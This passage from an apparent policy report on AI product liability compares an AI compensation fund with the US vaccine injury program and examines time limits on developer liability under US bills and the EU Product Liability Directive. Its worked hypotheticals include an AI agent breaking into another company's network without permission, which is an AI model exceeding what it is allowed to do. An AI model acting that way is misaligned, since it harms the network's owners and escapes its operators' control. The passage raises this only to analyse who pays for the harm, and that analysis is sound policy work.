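Others want to improve the program instead. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, last introduced in 2022–2023, would move COVID-19 vaccines into the older program, add special masters, and raise the limits on awards in line with inflation. KFF reported in May 2026 that no such bill had advanced. Without more special masters, the transfer could overwhelm the older program. People had filed almost 11,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines by March 2026, and the older program would need more than eight years to work through them at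 its current pace.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., can change parts of the program without Congress. He has called it a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", and his allies want to add up to 300 conditions to the injury table. On 8 October 2026 his department announced a plan that includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). These measures don't change who gets compensation, but extra reports could be used to argue for expanding the table.

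Adding autism to the vaccine injury table could bankrupt the compensation fund. When an addition to the table makes people eligible, the law lets them claim for injuries that began up to eight years earlier. If 100,000 families each received $500,000, the program would owe $50 billion, more than ten times the fund's balance. No credible evidence links vaccines to autism, so opponents could challenge the change in court, but the program would face great uncertainty in the meantime.

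A liability shield therefore lasts only while Congress and the agency that runs the fund support it. The vaccine shield has lasted four decades, which is a long time for such an arrangement, and much of the present hostility to it comes from a general distrust of vaccines. But critics also have legitimate complaints about slow decisions, outdated limits and the COVID-19 program's record. If an AI developer released a model because it expected protection, a later Congress could remove that protection, perhaps after the disaster for which the developer needed it.

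### What an AI fund could do differently

Engstrom argues that no-fault systems work best when anyone can see what caused the injury, as in most car crashes. Good logs often make the cause that clear when an AI agent does harm, so a fund could probably settle many of those claims without a hearing. The cause is harder to establish in suicides after heavy chatbot use, as it is in vaccine injuries, so these claims will probably lead to the same expert disputes and delays.

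Who decides causation also matters. The US health secretary opposes petitioners in vaccine cases, controls the injury table and promotes vaccination, which gives each side a reason to suspect the office of bias. For the reopened September 11 fund, a separate health program certifies that a person's illness is related to the attacks, and the fund then calculates the payment. An AI fund could similarly leave causation to technical investigators with no responsibility for promoting AI or protecting the fund's balance.

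Any list of covered AI injuries would need faster updates than the vaccine table gets. The health department proposed adding shoulder injuries to the table in 2015 and did so in 2017. In two years, an AI developer may replace its models several times, so the list should describe events, such as an agent entering a network without the owner's permission, rather than particular models. Outside experts could review it every year. People would still fight over the entries that settle disputed questions, which are also the entries that save the most time.

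Lawmakers would also have to decide whether new entries apply to past injuries. Covering past injuries could let one addition empty the fund, but excluding them would leave the first victims of a newly recognized failure with nothing. The vaccine law's eight-year limit on past injuries is a reasonable compromise, but an AI fund might need a shorter one until it had built up reserves.

The epidemic case would strain a fund's staff as well as its money. If the epidemic produced 200,000 claims, a system that decided 1,300 a year would need about 150 years. The vaccine program has had smaller versions of this problem. It expected about 1,000 claims for injuries that predated it and received more than 4,000, and later it received over 5,500 autism claims. Establishing once, for all victims, that the criminals had used a covered model, as suggested earlier, would also reduce the workload. Staff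 would then only have to confirm that each claimant had caught the disease and apply a fixed scale of payments.

The money would still run out, because a fund the size of the vaccine program's could pay about nine cents for each dollar of the $50 billion loss. If it paid claims in the order they arrived, people who fell ill later might get nothing, so cutting every award equally would be fairer. Congress might add money, as it did for the September 11 fund in 2019, but victims could not count on this.

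Under the vaccine law, people injured before the program began regain the right to sue if Congress fails to fund an instalment of their award. An AI law could likewise let epidemic victims sue the developer for whatever the fund did not pay. This would give developers a reason to keep the fund solvent, but the right to sue would help victims little if they still had to prove that the model had probably caused their illness.

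## How long should a developer stay liable for a released model?

Lawmakers have to decide when a developer's liability for an old model ends. The 1994 aircraft law ends a manufacturer's liability 18 years after delivery. A new European law, which covers software marketed from 9 December 2026, generally ends it after ten years. Such limits matter little for models that developers run on their own servers and soon replace, but could matter a great deal for downloadable models.

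### The reasons for a time limit

One argument for a statute of repose is that a product in use for many years has been shown to be safe. Suppose a design flaw causes one crash per 100,000 flight hours, and aircraft of that design fly a million hours a year. Over 18 years, the flaw will cause about 180 crashes, and investigators will almost certainly have found it. If one of these aircraft crashes in its 25th year, the cause is more likely to be wear or poor maintenance than an undiscovered design flaw.

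Evidence also gets lost over time. After two decades, the engineers who designed a part may have died, and the company may have thrown away its test results. Insurers need to know when they can stop setting money aside for a product. Without a time limit, a company that releases two products a year could be sued over two more products each year, if people keep using the old ones. A ten-year limit keeps the total at about 20.

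The main objection to a statute of repose is that it can bar a claim before the injury happens. It also protects careless companies as much as careful ones. And if old products are safe, few people will have reason to sue over them anyway. The aircraft makers answered that even weak claims are expensive, and Beech's legal bills support this.

### Does the reasoning fit AI?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT less than two years later, so an 18-year limit would not have affected claims over its use there. Models with openly released weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are more like old aircraft. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 and cannot recall the copies. A developer that stopped releasing open models could still face claims over its old ones, as Cessna did in the years when it built no piston aircraft.

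The argument from experience is weaker for AI. A popular model gets so much use that common failures soon appear, but ordinary use reveals little about rare misuse. After ten years of harmless use for emails and code, a model might still be able to help criminals start an epidemic. An aircraft also does much the same job at 30 years old as at three, whereas a model can become more dangerous as people connect it to new tools and find new ways around its safeguards.

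Models don't wear out as physical products do, so wear can't explain a late failure. Some of the evidence also lasts better. If someone has kept a copy of the model that caused the harm, a court can have experts run it repeatedly. But records of what the developer knew before release can still disappear. Even under the six-year record-keeping rule in Tsalidis's product liability bill, a developer could lawfully have deleted them by the time someone sued over a ten-year-old model.

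Insurers need an end date for liability at least as much for AI as for aircraft, since they know less about the risk. But even without an end date, many claims over old models should weaken with time. By 2037, criminals could probably get better help from newer models than from one released in 2027. The victims of an epidemic would then struggle to prove that it would not have happened without the older model.

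### The European Union's ten-year limit

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and lists software as a product. This settles for Europe whether software is a product, a question American courts are still debating in the chatbot cases. According to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025, which left this directive as its main no-fault liability law for harm from AI.

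Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hacked company in the agent case would get nothing from it. Individuals can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. People who fell ill in the epidemic case could claim, and the criminals' part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owed.

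Victims still have to prove a defect and causation. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely, though the developer can rebut the presumption. This might not help the epidemic victims in the earlier example, because there is only a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference, and few courts would call that likely.

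A victim has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They must also sue within ten years of when the manufacturer first supplied the product in the EU, or within 25 years if they could not sue in time because their injury was slow to appear.

Suppose a developer puts a model on the European market in January 2027. In 2028 the model gives a patient bad advice that causes a cancer, which doctors find in 2045. The patient can still sue, because the 25-year limit for illnesses that are slow to appear runs until January 2052. But if criminals use the model to start an epidemic in March 2037, the victims are two months too late, because the ordinary ten-year limit ended in January. They cannot use the 25-year limit, because their illness was not slow to appear.

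Those victims could still try a negligence claim under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The directive also allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot recover from anyone under its rules. A country could use such a scheme to pay people hurt after the ten years. But countries cannot cap or exclude liability under the directive, so none could give certified developers Ball's full immunity from claims under it.

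The directive also makes manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defense if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while it still controlled the product, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that learns in 2031 of a dangerous flaw in its 2027 model and doesn't fix it can be liable for the resulting harm.

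Liability for open models depends largely on whether they qualify for an exemption for free, open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". Software does not qualify just because it is free, since the definition of supplying a product commercially includes giving it away. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt. Open models from large developers probably wouldn't be exempt either, although no court has yet applied the exemption to one.

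### Which countries have put the directive into law

The new rules apply to products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which also has a ten-year limit but does not mention software.

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October.

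Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Austria had no government bill before parliament by 4 December. Bulgaria's government had not submitted its draft by 27 November, though the draft would apply the new rules retroactively, according to Wolf Theiss. In countries that miss the deadline, people hurt by a new AI model may have to rely on the old rules until the national law changes.

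### When would the period start?

A time limit needs a starting date, which is hard to choose for a product that keeps changing. Suppose a developer launches a model in January 2027 and updates it every month. If a ten-year period runs from the original launch, a dangerous update in January 2036 exposes the developer to claims for only one year. If every update restarts the period for the whole model, liability never ends while the updates continue, even for flaws present at launch.

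The aircraft law offers a compromise because it sets a separate liability period for each new part. Under a similar rule for AI, the 2036 update would have its own period and the original model would keep its old one. This would work well for separate components, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It is harder to apply to retraining, which can change billions of weights at once, so no single part can be identified as the cause of a harm.

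Experts could deal with this by comparing versions. Suppose the updated agent breaks into a test network in 20 of every 1,000 runs, and the previous version does so in one. If the updated agent breaks into a real network under similar conditions, there is about a 95% chance that the break-in would not have happened without the update. The comparison requires a copy of the previous version, so a law with separate periods should require developers to keep one.

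Under European Union rules, a "substantial modification" restarts the ten-year liability period for the whole product, but an ordinary update does not. Where product safety rules don't define the term, a change counts if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the kind of danger. A security patch should not count, but giving a chatbot control of its users' computers might. One weakness is that a developer could list every upgrade it can imagine in its first assessment, so that none of them would restart the period.

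Customers also change models, often by fine-tuning them (training them further on their own data). If a customer substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then markets the result, the directive treats the customer as a manufacturer, and a new ten-year period begins. The customer is not liable for defects in parts of the model that its changes did not affect. If the fine-tuning takes place on the developer's own service, the developer has presumably consented to it and remains responsible too. Lawyers will probably argue about whether an open license that permits modification counts as consent.

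Under Tsalidis's bill, the developer of a model that someone else has changed remains its manufacturer if the developer knew, or should have known, that releasing the model would make the change possible. Developers know that people remove safeguards from open models, so they could rarely escape liability by blaming whoever removed them.

Suppose another company builds the 2027 model into a medical device and launches it in 2035. The aircraft law's rule for parts would start a new period for the model when the company installed it. Under the directive, patients could sue the device's maker until 2045. It is less clear whether they could sue the model's developer after 2037, because the wording is ambiguous about whether the developer's ten years run from the model's release or the device's launch. If they run from the device's launch, a developer could remain exposed to lawsuits for as long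 as other companies keep building its model into new products.

The aircraft law starts the liability period when each aircraft is delivered, which makes sense because each one ages separately. If the period for a model started at each download, someone hurt by a new copy of a 12-year-old model could sue, while someone hurt by an old copy could not. The copies are identical, so the date the developer released that version is a better starting point.

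### Time limits in American bills

Two leading American proposals on AI product liability contain no statute of repose. The AI LEAD Act's four-year deadline for suing starts when the victim discovers the harm, or should have. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the Act mentions extra time for minors but no outer limit. The Act would apply to suits over harm that occurred before Congress passed it. Tsalidis's bill would cover any harm after it took effect, however old the model was. Another state or federal bill may contain a limit written for AI, but if so, it has played little part in the main arguments over liability.

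Existing state law might limit how long developers stay liable. Tsalidis's bill would bring frontier models under state product liability law, and some states have a statute of repose for products. Indiana, for instance, generally bars product liability suits that begin more than ten years after the product's first delivery. If Indiana passed the bill as written, its courts would probably apply that limit to AI models, even though the legislature chose it with physical goods in mind.

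### How time limits affect patching, monitoring and withdrawal

The choice of limit affects whether a developer maintains its old models. Suppose a four-year-old model has a flaw that causes $3 million of expected harm a year, and a $2 million patch would reduce this to $2 million a year. People will use the model for at least ten more years, so the patch is clearly worth buying. The table shows the developer's expected payments from now on, ignoring interest and assuming that victims can prove their claims.

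| Time limit | Cost without the patch | Cost with the patch | Does the developer patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years from release | $0 | $2 million | No |
| Ten years from release | $18 million | $14 million | Yes |
| Ten years, and any update restarts the period for the whole model | $18 million | $22 million | No |
| Ten years, and an update starts a new period only for harm that it causes | $18 million | $14 million, plus any harm the patch causes | Yes, if the patch is safe |

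A short liability period removes the developer's financial reason to fix a model that people still use. Restarting the period after every update can be just as bad, because the developer can avoid extra years of liability by leaving a flaw unfixed. The European Union's rule mostly avoids this problem, since a patch that only makes a product safer does not restart the ten-year liability period.

Developers can realistically withdraw only the models they run themselves. If an old hosted model earns $1 million a year and causes $3 million of harm, its developer will shut it down while liable for that harm, but keep it running once a time limit on liability has expired. For hosted models, the time limit should therefore start when the developer stops running the model. The aircraft law similarly leaves manufacturers liable for careless servicing.

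A developer cannot shut down an open model after releasing it, so a long time limit on liability mainly affects whether it releases the model at all. After release, the developer can still publish patches and warnings. These may prevent accidents like the agent case, because most businesses don't want their agents to break into other companies, but they will do little to prevent the epidemic case, because criminals can keep using the unpatched version.

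Time limits can also discourage monitoring if they depend on what a developer knew. If a limit has an exception for concealment, as the aircraft law's does, a developer might prefer not to test its old models, because it cannot conceal a flaw it has never found. Under the directive, a developer that never looked for a defect can defend itself only by proving that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. Countries can exclude this defense in some circumstances, and Finland plans to keep doing so, according to Reed Smith.
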